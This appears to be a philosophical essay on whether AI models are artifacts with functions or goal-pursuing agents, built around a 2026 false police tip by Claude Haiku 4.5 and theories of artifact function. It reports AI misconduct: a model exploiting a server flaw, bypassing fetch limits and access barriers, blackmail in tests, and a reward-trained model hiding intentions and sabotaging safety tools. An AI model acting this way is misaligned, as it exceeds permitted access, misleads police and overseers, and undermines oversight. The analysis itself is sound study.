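# Should AI safety treat models as designed artifacts with functions or as agents with goals?

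## Two ways of describing an AI model

People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, describe those systems in two ways. The first treats an AI model as an artifact, a thing people made to serve a purpose. Its function is what it is supposed to do, and it malfunctions when it fails to do that, as a smoke alarm can. The second treats the model as an agent, a system whose goals explain its behaviour, and the danger is that it pursues the wrong ones. Many writers on AI safety use both descriptions, sometimes in the same paragraph. The two do not always lead to the same conclusions, and a small incident from the summer of 2026 shows where they differ.

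### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Haiku 4.5 as a small, fast model that is particularly effective at coding and operating a computer. Nobody had asked the model to contact the police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic later said they "did not rule out form submissions".

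One of the random pages was about a homicide and had a tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's account, notes that the page contained no description. Claude also asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but it left the name and contact fields blank.

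The tip went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, but Anthropic's note gives the date as 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

On 9 October, Anthropic published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others. In those, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that all of these had minimal real-world impact. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*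 (2026).

The incident can be described as a product failure in a test rig. Anthropic's software sent a text-generating model to random pages on the live web with a list of forbidden actions that omitted forms. On a page with a form, the model filled it in and sent it, which was roughly what the task called for. Nothing kept the rig away from police sites, and nobody noticed for ten weeks. An engineer given this description will want to know which component was supposed to stop the submission, whether other rigs have the same gap, and why the monitoring missed it.

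In the agent description, Claude read a page about a real murder, made up a memory, and sent it to the police as if it were a witness. It may even have been considering its rules at the time, since a ban on entering personal data would explain the blank name field. The natural questions are then about Claude's goals and beliefs. Did it think the site was real? Would it have sent the tip if it had expected a detective to read it? If someone had forbidden it to submit forms, would it have stopped, or looked for an email address instead?

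The police department described the AI as an artifact with functions. Its statement, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), told technology companies to prevent "their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement" and did not mention the system's motives. Anthropic described Claude both as an artifact and as an agent with goals. Bot Mutiny quoted the company's view that, in submitting the tip, Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic added that further analysis might change its mind.

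The company described most of the other cases with a different word, "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete its task works around the obstacle when it should stop. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and used the flaw to run commands on the server.

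A missing instruction explains very little of that. Each step is there because the next one depends on it, and an engineer who blocked only that script would have reason to expect the model to try another way in. The Philadelphia tip has no such chain of steps, and one more instruction might well have prevented it. That is uncertain because Fortune also mentions another case, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

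### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of handling such choices without first settling what the system really is. His paper "Intentional Systems" (1971) and book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguish three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The paper's running example is a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. This assumes very little and in principle gives the most accurate predictions. For the chess computer, it would mean tracing every voltage through the circuits to predict the next move, which would take far longer than the game. People fall back on the physical stance when something breaks. If the computer goes dark in the middle of a game, the fault is more likely to be in the power supply than in the program.

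The design stance takes less work. One predicts what a thing will do from what it is designed to do, assuming that one knows the design and that the thing is working properly. A player who has read the chess program and knows that it looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces can predict its moves without knowing any electronics. The player can predict its bad moves too, because it will fall into a trap that closes on the fifth move every time. The predictions go wrong when the thing no longer works as designed. For example, knowing what thermometers are for doesn't help predict what a mercury thermometer will do at 500 °C.

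Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. With the chess computer, they assume it wants to win and knows the board, find the best available move, and expect it to play that move. Dennett thought this was a human opponent's best hope against the better programs, because even their designers could no longer predict their play from the design.

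It is also the riskiest of the three because its predictions depend on the assumption of rationality. If a program is weak, the strategy predicts strong moves that the program doesn't make. Stephen Stich, another philosopher, objected that people often have irrational beliefs and desires, which the strategy doesn't cover. For simple devices, it adds no predictive power. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer gives the same prediction as its design does, and raises needless questions about the thermostat's mental state.

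On this view, a stance is justified if it predicts well, and the same person can use different stances on the same machine within an hour. Some definitions of agency require more than that, and critics of Dennett hold that whether a thing has a mind is a fact about it, regardless of which stance is convenient for predicting it. But the predictive test is a useful start. The intentional stance works well for Mythos Preview at the university, because most of its steps make sense if we assume it aimed to finish the analysis. The stance works less well for Haiku 4.5 in Philadelphia, because it is hard to name a purpose that an anonymous tip with nothing in it would serve, other than completing an example task.

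That leaves the design stance, which requires knowing the design. Programmers had written every line of the chess program of 1971, yet a program's play could still surprise them. Dennett later recalled a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early, although no line of its code stated such a rule. The problem is much larger with a language model because of how people make one.

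### How people make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, typically billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output.

The first stage, pretraining, uses a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The training software shows the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. For each weight, the software calculates whether a tiny increase or a tiny decrease would reduce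 the penalty, and adjusts the weight in that direction. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice.

Further training turns this into something that answers questions. Developers collect example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, and train the model on those with the same penalty. They also train it by reward. The model writes many answers to a problem, which are scored by human raters, a second model trained to imitate them, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. The software then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is a number that doesn't show which feature of the answer earned it, so a shortcut that scores well without solving the problem gets the same reinforcement as a real solution. Researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking.

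The last two parts are the instructions and the scaffold. The instructions are ordinary text that the developer or customer places ahead of the user's. A language model by itself can only produce text, and the scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, the model writes a request to open a web page, the scaffold opens the page and adds its contents to the text, and the model continues from there. In Philadelphia, the model wrote the tip and the command to submit it, and other software carried out the command.

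People design much of this. They choose the shape of the network, the penalty, the texts, the example conversations and the rewards, and they write the instructions and the scaffold. But nobody chooses the weights or writes the habits that come with them, and some of those habits surprise the company that did the training. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests and came to believe that the behaviour began with internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic also says the behaviour is gone from newer models. If the company is right about the cause, strangers writing about something else contributed to the behaviour of a commercial product, and no design plan for that product would have shown their influence.

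Reward can have side effects of the same kind. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on an experimental model that the company trained on real coding environments it uses to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The headline describes the finding in agent terms. An engineer could describe it in artifact terms by saying that reinforcing one behaviour changed several others that nobody was measuring at the time. Both are fair summaries. Whether something that arose this way has functions, as a brake does, depends on one's theory of function.

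### Weights, persona, system, product

"Claude" can refer to at least four things, and many arguments about whether "the model" is a tool or an agent run them together.

The weights are a file of numbers that does nothing on its own, and the same file can be used in many products. The persona is the character that the weights tend to produce after training, a helpful assistant with a name, a manner and certain scruples. It is a pattern in the text, and it can slip or give way to another character. The tip is hard to classify because "I recall seeing someone" is something a human witness would say. Claude may have been writing sample text for a form, or the assistant character may have lapsed for a moment.

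The scaffolded system consists of the weights, the instructions and the software that gives the model tools. Only this whole system acts on the outside world. Without a browser, Haiku 4.5 could have written the same false tip, but the tip would not have left Anthropic.

The product is what a company sells, with a version name, documentation, terms of use and support. Haiku 4.5 has been a product since October 2025, but no customer was using it when it wrote to the police. Anthropic was testing it with its own setup and instructions. Calling the incident a product failure is therefore slightly imprecise, because the system that failed was a scaffolded one containing the same weights as the product. Whether those weights would do something similar for a customer depends on how much of the trouble came from the instructions and how much from the training.

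Companies also mix the levels. The abstract of Anthropic's document on Haiku 4.5 says it assesses the model's safeguards, its potential for misuse in making dangerous weapons, its alignment, and its potential welfare. A safety file for a chemical or a machine tool could also cover safeguards and misuse, but it would not cover welfare.

### Who leans which way

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leans towards describing AI models as agents. *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that a machine with a fixed objective will pursue it against people's interests wherever the objective leaves out something they care about. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, leans the same way. *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off to achieve almost any final goal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists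 at Princeton, lean towards describing AI as ordinary technology. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and treats it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

Russell and Bostrom wrote before chat assistants existed, largely about systems with an explicit objective, which a language model's weights do not contain. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the incidents of 2026. Because these authors had different systems in mind, their disagreement is hard to judge in general terms. It is easier to apply both descriptions to particular problems and see which works better for each.

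The two descriptions can be compared on four tasks. The first is working out what went wrong after an incident like the one in Philadelphia, since a gap in the instructions needs a different fix from a model with the wrong goal. The second is writing down what a model should do, given that every list of forbidden actions will leave something out. The third is deciding who is responsible for harm, a question that would have arisen in Philadelphia if a detective had spent a week on the tip. The fourth is building the next system so that either kind of failure does less damage.

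## What it is for an artifact to have a function

Calling the Philadelphia tip a product failure assumes that the test rig was supposed to do something else. What a thing is supposed to do can differ from what it does. A worn-out brake no longer slows the car, but we call it broken because slowing the car is still its function. A pebble isn't supposed to do anything, so it can't fail, whether it rolls down the beach or stays where it is.

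It is hard to say where the "supposed to" comes from. Part of the answer seems easy for artifacts, because people make them for a reason. The standard definition of an artifact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains, excludes wood shavings, because nobody set out to make them, and a stick picked up and thrown for a dog, because nobody modified it. But the definition doesn't settle whose purpose counts when makers and users want different things, or what happens to the purpose when the object cannot serve it.

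There are four main theories of function, and a few cases show how they differ. A decorator levers the lid off a tin of paint with a screwdriver. A car's brake fails. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, which is not part of its function even though doctors listen to it. Play-Doh was a paste for cleaning wallpaper until nursery-school children started modelling with it and the manufacturer relaunched it as a toy.

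The remaining case comes from a 1976 paper by the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak. The scientist notices, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can fix it, so the leak continues. Hardly anyone would say the leak has a function, but at least one well-known theory implies that it does.

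### Structure and purpose

Taking a machine apart will not reveal its function. *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (De Ridder, 2006) discusses Peter Kroes's example of the Newcomen steam engine, which drove water pumps. Steam fills a cylinder and cold water condenses it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then moves a piston, which moves a great beam. A full explanation of this kind shows that the engine can drive a pump, but not that it is for driving pumps, because someone could also use it to tear things apart, and the physics would explain that equally well. Similarly, an electric guitar can be used to play music or to smash loudspeakers.

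Kroes and Anthonie Meijers built a research programme around this point, called the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts. *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) summarises it. An artifact is a physical structure, and it also has a purpose that depends on what people want and believe. Nobody can deduce the purpose from the structure, or the structure from the purpose. For example, the word "clock" covers any timekeeping device, whatever is inside it. Someone who had never seen a pencil might discover that it can make marks on paper, but could not learn from the wood and lead that it is for writing.

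Aristotle made a related point about a wooden bed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. If you bury the bed, it rots, or the wood puts out a shoot. Wood grows by its own nature, but it is a bed because a carpenter made it into one.

De Ridder concludes that we can explain how a thing does what it does by examining only the thing itself, but that to explain why one of its many capacities is its function, we have to look outside it, at its designers, users or history. A mechanic needs both explanations, since the only way to find out what has gone wrong in an engine is to compare how it is working with how it was supposed to work.

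### What the designer intended

On the simplest theory, an artifact's function is whatever its designer meant it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander takes this view of artifacts, although she explains the functions of hearts and wings differently. An artifact has a function if its designer "believes or hopes" that it will have a certain effect and selects it for that purpose. It need not have produced that effect before, or even be able to.

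In her contribution to Houkes and Vermaas's collection, Lynne Rudder Baker defines a malfunction as an artifact's failure to perform its intended function. The function must be physically possible, and the failure must happen while a competent operator is trying to use the artifact in the conditions it is meant for. If a driver presses the brake pedal and the car keeps its speed, the brakes have malfunctioned. A car that won't start because it is out of petrol has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that a two-year-old can't operate.

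The theory gives the right answer about the gas leak, which nobody intended. It does not apply to the heart, unless hearts have a designer. It has more trouble when people use things in ways the designer never thought of. Neander lets users' intentions count too, so someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function. By the same reasoning, the decorator gives the screwdriver the function of opening paint. But then a screwdriver that bends under the lid has failed at its function just as much as one that can't turn a screw. If only the designer's intention counts instead, Play-Doh remained a wallpaper cleaner, however many children were modelling with it, until the company intended it for something else.

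De Ridder's main objection is that intentions are too easy to form. A mad designer may intend to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks, but that doesn't make the result a spacecraft. Baker has a possible answer, which she developed for magic amulets and perpetual motion machines. She accepts that an amulet has the function of protecting its owner, because people made it for that. But since no amulet could do this, she does not count its failure as a malfunction. The answer is consistent, and it sounds right for amulets. But it also implies that the matchstick object has the function of flying through space, and ascribing that function to it is of no use to anyone who has to build or repair things.

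### Use plans

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tried to keep people's purposes in the theory of function while requiring some evidence that the artifact works. Their basic concept is the use plan, a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal, where at least one action involves handling the artifact. The use plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. They hold that engineers design these plans along with the objects, and that an object has its function only relative to a plan.

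As Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, explain, the theory combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories, which gives it its name. De Ridder sets out the conditions. A person is justified in ascribing to an artifact x the function of doing f, relative to a use plan p and a body of evidence A, if and only if:

- I (intentional): the person believes that x can do f when someone uses it according to p, and that if p succeeds, this is partly because x can do f.
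- C (causal role): the person can justify both of these beliefs on the basis of A.
- E (evolutionary): the people who developed p deliberately chose x for its capacity to do f, and deliberately communicated p to others.

The evidence can be modest. A shopper may rely on the writing on the box, while an engineer usually has prototype tests and a scientific explanation. "Evolution" here means that designers pass plans on to users, who pass them on to other users. These are conditions for being justified in ascribing a function, and they leave open what makes the ascription true. This fits the broader argument in *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) that functions cannot be the cornerstone of an account of what artifacts are.

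The matchstick spacecraft fails condition C, because nobody could justify believing that it will fly. The gas leak has no use plan. Play-Doh has had two use plans, and gained the second when people began telling each other that children could model with it. Opening paint with a screwdriver is also a plan that people have long passed on, so it meets the conditions. A use that the decorator tried once and never mentioned to anyone would not meet them.

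A broken brake is a problem for condition I if the driver knows it is broken. De Ridder gives the example of a phone whose microphone a practical joker has removed. As long as the owner doesn't know, the owner still has good reason to believe that the phone can transmit speech, and so can still ascribe that function to it. Once the owner finds out and stops believing this, condition I fails, and the phone seems to lose its function just when someone wants to complain that it doesn't work. De Ridder proposes changing condition I so that the owner need only believe that the phone has or should have the capacity.

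This puts "should" into the definition, but a theory of function was meant to explain that "should". De Ridder replies that it has an independent source in the designers' competence and in what they told people to expect. He compares two failed expectations about a car. In one, the owner turns the key and the engine doesn't start. In the other, a child who always fell asleep to the sound of the engine stays awake. Past experience supports both expectations equally, but the owner can say that the car ought to have done what was expected only in the first case, because engineers built it to provide transport and the law holds them to that. I think this defence works for anything that comes from a competent designer who made promises about it, but something without such a designer would need another source for its "should".

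The philosopher Beth Preston raised a different objection in *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to an early version of the theory. She argued that the theory failed the first requirement Houkes and Vermaas had set for it, which was to distinguish an artifact's proper functions from its accidental ones. If a plan is enough to give an artifact a function, then turning screws and opening paint cans are equally functions of a screwdriver. The natural response is to rank the plans. A shop will refund a screwdriver that can't turn screws but not one that bent under a paint lid, because the maker promised only the first use. That does separate the two functions, but the distinction now depends on commerce and law as much as on anyone's intention.

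### Causal roles

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) gives an account of function that is meant to cover both biology and engineering and mentions neither intentions nor origins. He attacks the assumption that a thing's function explains why the thing is there, though he grants that it can for artifacts. If you ask why a sundial has a pointer, "because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, since that is why someone put it there. But suppose the pointer is a lump of masonry that fell on a mosaic floor when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is to show the time, but nobody put it there to do that.

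According to Cummins, a function explains how a larger system does something. A part has the function of doing f, relative to an analysis of what the whole system can do, if the part can do f and this ability helps explain the system's capacity. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a spam filter, which has a causal role within an email management system. One can establish that role without knowing who wrote the filter or why.

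This theory accounts for repurposing. Play-Doh took on a new role as soon as it became part of a modelling class, and a screwdriver has the role of a lever when a decorator uses it to open a tin of paint. Cummins adds that standard use may give a function to something nobody made, such as a stone that someone regularly uses to sharpen knives.

The heart's beating explains how the body makes a rhythmic noise, so making noise seems to be one of the heart's functions. Cummins replies that not every such analysis is worth giving. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when it takes a lot of organisation to get from one to the other. Pumping helps to explain how the body delivers oxygen to every tissue, which is a complex ability, whereas the heart's sound explains only why the body makes a noise. An analysis of how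 doctors diagnose heart disease would be more interesting, and the sound does have a function relative to that one. Even the gas leak has a role in an analysis of how the laboratory keeps the scientist unconscious. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a causal role doesn't imply that anything ought to happen.

For the same reason, the theory has trouble with the broken brake. It bases a brake's function on the ability to slow the car, so a brake without that ability lacks the function and can't be failing to perform it. Some defenders of causal roles reply that a brake's function is what brakes of its type typically contribute to cars, and that a broken brake fails to make that contribution. This works as long as most brakes of the type work. If a factory mistake disabled every brake of a new type, there would be no typical contribution for them to fail to make, even though this is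 when the manufacturer most needs to be able to call the brakes defective.

### Selected effects

An artifact's history provides a standard for what it should do, even if every existing copy is broken. In the simplest version of this account, from Larry Wright's paper "Functions" (1973), the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. Screwdrivers are in toolboxes because they turn screws.

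Boorse used the gas hose as a counterexample to this formula. The leak is there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. The release of gas is also a consequence of the leak's being there. The leak therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, so the formula implies that its function is to release chlorine into the laboratory. Cummins objected more generally that Wright's "because" needed explaining as much as "function" did.

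Ruth Millikan and Neander supplied an explanation by interpreting "because" in terms of selection. On their theories, the function of an organism's part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Millikan extends the idea to artifacts, which people copy. Manufacturers keep making brakes because earlier brakes slowed cars, so even a brake that cannot slow a car has that function. The leak has no function on this account because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and was not selected over other leaks for releasing more gas.

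Millikan also observes that Boorse and many others assume the task is to analyse what people mean by the word "function". An odd imaginary case can refute such an analysis, but she is offering a theoretical definition, which should be judged by how much it explains. I would not rely too heavily on this defence, because the requirement of copying already deals with the leak example.

Cummins objected that selection cannot explain why an organism has a part. Mutation and inheritance put the part there, and selection only removes the organisms that do badly. Single-celled creatures in fresh water have a small organ, the contractile vacuole, that pumps out excess water. Some of their marine relatives have the same organ but no excess water to pump out, and Cummins thought the organ was almost certainly present in both for the same reason. The usual reply is that selection explains something about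 the population. As Justin Garson says, function statements are often meant to explain a trait's existence, form or distribution. When biologists say that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they mean to explain why zebras have stripes.

The objection is even weaker for artifacts. A manufacturer can look at how last year's brakes performed and change the design, whereas natural selection cannot rewrite a genetic plan. Cummins partly concedes this in a footnote about a designer who sees something work in one system and puts something similar into another.

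New inventions are a more serious problem. The first can opener had no ancestors, so it seems to have had no function, and if it didn't open cans, nobody could have called that a failure. Millikan's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that a new thing can derive its function from whatever produced it. For example, a chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been before. That shade has no history, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the surroundings, so the new brown has the derived function of camouflage. Human intentions also have an evolved function, which is to produce whatever will accomplish their purpose. If someone intends to make a can opener, the resulting device has the derived function of opening cans, however badly it works.

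This gives the failed prototype a function by bringing back the designer's intention, and some defenders of selected effects would rather say that it has none. It is harder to deny that fertility charms have a function, because people have copied them for centuries, apparently for a purpose. But the theory normally requires that earlier copies succeeded, and none of them did. Medicines that don't work raise the same problem.

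This account gives the right result for Play-Doh. Modelling became its function once the manufacturer was making more of it because children liked modelling with it, though the change may not have happened on a particular day. The screwdriver's usefulness with paint is a side effect until someone starts making screwdrivers for that reason.

### Comparing the theories

| Theory | Can a broken thing malfunction? | Does it allow accidental functions? | Must a designer understand the mechanism? |
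|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Yes | Only if users' intentions count, and then they are hard to tell from proper functions | No, belief or hope is enough |
| ICE theory | Yes, with De Ridder's repair | Yes, under plans that users develop and pass on | Not fully, but someone needs good evidence that the thing works |
| Causal roles | No, unless the type sets the standard | Yes, without marking them as accidental | No |
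| Selected effects | Yes | No, they are only useful effects | No |

Preston's own view combines the last two rows. Artifacts have proper functions, which come from a history of selection, and what she calls system functions, which are causal roles. The proper function of a plate is to hold food, but a plate can also serve as a saucer for a potted plant or as a weight for pressing water out of tofu. I find this more convincing than any attempt to explain all functions with one theory. We need to know the causal roles of a machine's parts to understand how it works, but to say that it is broken we need a separate standard, which can come from a designer's promises or from a history of copying.

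None of the theories requires a designer to understand the mechanism completely. People brewed beer and made steel long before anyone could explain either process. This matters for trained neural networks, because their makers can test what the networks do much more easily than they can explain it.

### What a device outputs and what the output is for

People usually want a device's immediate effect for the sake of something further. Philosophers of technology therefore distinguish a device's effect function from its purpose function, a distinction that Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) take up in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to tighten or loosen screws. Its purpose function is the state of affairs that this is meant to help bring about, such as a painting hanging on the wall. The screwdriver can fulfill its effect function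 even when its purpose function isn't fulfilled, for example if it tightens the screw perfectly but the plaster crumbles and the painting falls down.

Their medical example is a well-known program, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that classified patients with pneumonia as at high or low risk of death. Its purpose was triage, or deciding who most needed care. The program rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which accurately reflected the records, where they died less often. But they died less often because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous and treated them aggressively in intensive care. For triage, a hospital needs to know how likely patients are to die without such treatment. If it had used the ratings to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

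The program thus performed its effect function but could not serve its purpose function. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because it would still have predicted those deaths correctly. Caruana and colleagues recommended simpler models that people can read. Ratti and Zuchowski argue instead that the developers should have recognised that data of this kind could not support triage, however readable the model was. They are right that the problem came from the data, but somebody has to think of asking what the records reflect, and a doctor who can see that a model counts asthma as lowering the risk of death is more likely to ask.

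Whether the program malfunctioned depends on which function is meant. On Baker's definition, it malfunctioned as a triage tool but not as a predictor of deaths in the records. Sorting patients by their untreated risk is physically possible, and the program failed to do it because of its design. A complaint that "the system doesn't work" could refer to either function, but retraining the program on more of the same records would address only problems with predicting deaths in those records.

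Sometimes the purpose itself is at fault. Ratti and Zuchowski also mention software that classifies photographs of faces to detect criminality. It may sort the photographs consistently, but its categories have no basis in the evidence about crime. If faces do not reveal criminality, the software resembles Baker's amulet, because people made it for a purpose that nothing could fulfil. By her definition it therefore cannot malfunction, even if the police wrongly stop someone because of it.

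## Whether trained networks have functions

The pneumonia program as a whole had a function, because its developers meant it to help hospitals decide which patients most needed care. It is less clear whether the parts inside such a program have functions. An engineer put the brake pads in a car to grip the disc, and they are faulty if they don't, but nobody put any particular part of a trained neural network there for a purpose.

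Each layer of a large network contains thousands of neurons, simple units that multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add them up and pass on a result. A "part" of the network can be a single neuron, a circuit of neurons that work together, or a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Suppose an engineer finds a circuit that makes a chatbot agree with whatever the user says. Before changing it, the engineer will want to know whether the circuit has gone wrong or is doing what it is there to do.

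### Hurshman's argument

The philosopher Clint Hurshman raised the problem in "Do opaque algorithms have functions?", a 2024 paper in the journal *Synthese*. The core of the argument, as summarised in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk that disputes it, comes down to three steps:

1. A part of an artifact has a function that comes from its makers' intentions only if the makers have the right beliefs about how that part works.
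2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque neural network.
3. So those parts have no functions that come from intentions.

The opening premise fits the ICE theory, which requires a justified belief that the thing can do its job. Neander's theory requires less, since a designer may only hope for an effect, but the hope must still be about something in particular. Before brewers knew about yeast, they added froth from the last batch because they knew it would start the next one. In contrast, nobody picks out a single neuron in a language model and hopes that it will do something.

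The second premise is about what engineers know. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that they understand how a network is trained but not the trained network itself. Students in a first course on machine learning often write their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the error. But they cannot survey the trained network, because it has too many dimensions, its parts combine nonlinearly, and training reaches the final weights by a partly random path. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), Anthropic similarly said that it knew exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour people see.

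Engineers chose some parts of a language model, such as the final step that turns its scores into probabilities, and they know what those parts are for. The argument therefore applies only to the parts that training produced. It doesn't apply to the chatbot as a whole, because the company that sells it has beliefs about its function.

Still, if intentions were the only source of functions, the circuit that makes the chatbot agree would be like the leak in Boorse's gas hose, with effects but no function. An engineer who called the circuit faulty would not be strictly correct. One could either accept the argument and look for another source of functions in the network's training, or deny that makers need beliefs about a part for their intentions to give it a function.

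### Functions from training

The idea that training gives parts their functions comes mostly from philosophers who want to know what the internal states of a brain or a network represent. Many of them favour a family of theories called teleosemantics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that these theories tie what a state represents to its function rather than to whatever causes it. For example, some activity in a frog's brain represents flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch them. If a drifting speck of dirt triggers the same activity, the response is a mistake. Without the function, the brain cells would still respond to both flies and specks, but neither response would count as a mistake.

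A language model has no ancestors of this kind, but the account of functions in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) does not require any. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea allows three kinds of process to give a system functions: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. Each of these processes determines which dispositions last.

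Training does seem to work this way. For each weight w, the software makes a small change according to the rule

w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the penalty for a bad prediction, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the penalty would change if w increased slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If strengthening a connection would make the right word more probable, ∂L/∂w is negative and the rule strengthens the connection. After many steps, the connection is strong because of how it lowered the penalty on earlier passages. This closely matches Wright's formula, on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Training also avoids the problem with the gas leak, which persisted only because the scientist had passed out, since training compares each weight with alternatives and nothing did that for the leak.

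Training is an imperfect match for natural selection, which works on a population of existing rivals that copy themselves, while training alters a single network. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that it is less clear whether language models undergo selection than whether they undergo something like learning. They reply that the people who make AI systems choose among designs, as the makers of other artifacts do, and that on Shea's theory learning alone is enough for a system to have functions.

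Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the simple example of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network assigns each category a probability for a given image, and the software then uses the correct label to adjust the weights. If a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, training tends to keep weights that let the pattern produce the answer "panda", because of that correlation. Butlin argues that this gives AlexNet a function but doesn't make it an agent.

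Some parts of a network will have no function on this account. A weight may stay near its random starting value because it never mattered much, and an effect may be a by-product of a useful one, as the heart's sound is a by-product of its pumping. The claim that training kept a circuit because of a certain effect is therefore a claim about the network's history and can be false.

What the training measured also matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens. Prediction alone doesn't require the output to be true, since a model that continues a page of false medical advice with more false medical advice has predicted well.

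Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a standard of truth in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters rank several answers to the same prompt according to written norms, which usually include honesty or truthfulness, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Since truthful answers are supposed to rank higher, success now depends partly on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, and that a false statement is a failure to perform it.

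Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training a network to predict can sometimes be enough to give it a function. Other researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find it plausible that working out the rules was the most efficient way to predict the next move. If so, predicting legal moves became one of its functions, even though it was trained only on text.

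A system can also have such a function and perform it badly. Animals that bolt at every shadow are usually wrong about predators, but a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator does, so their alarm system still has the function of detecting predators.

The weak point is the step from the written norms to the rankings. A company can tell its raters to reward the truth, but the reward model learns from the rankings they actually give. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a later Brains Blog post about the paper that internal states persist through this training because they help the model produce true answers. That holds as far as raters can recognise a true answer. Where they can't, the states persist because they help the model produce answers that raters like.

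### Functions from use

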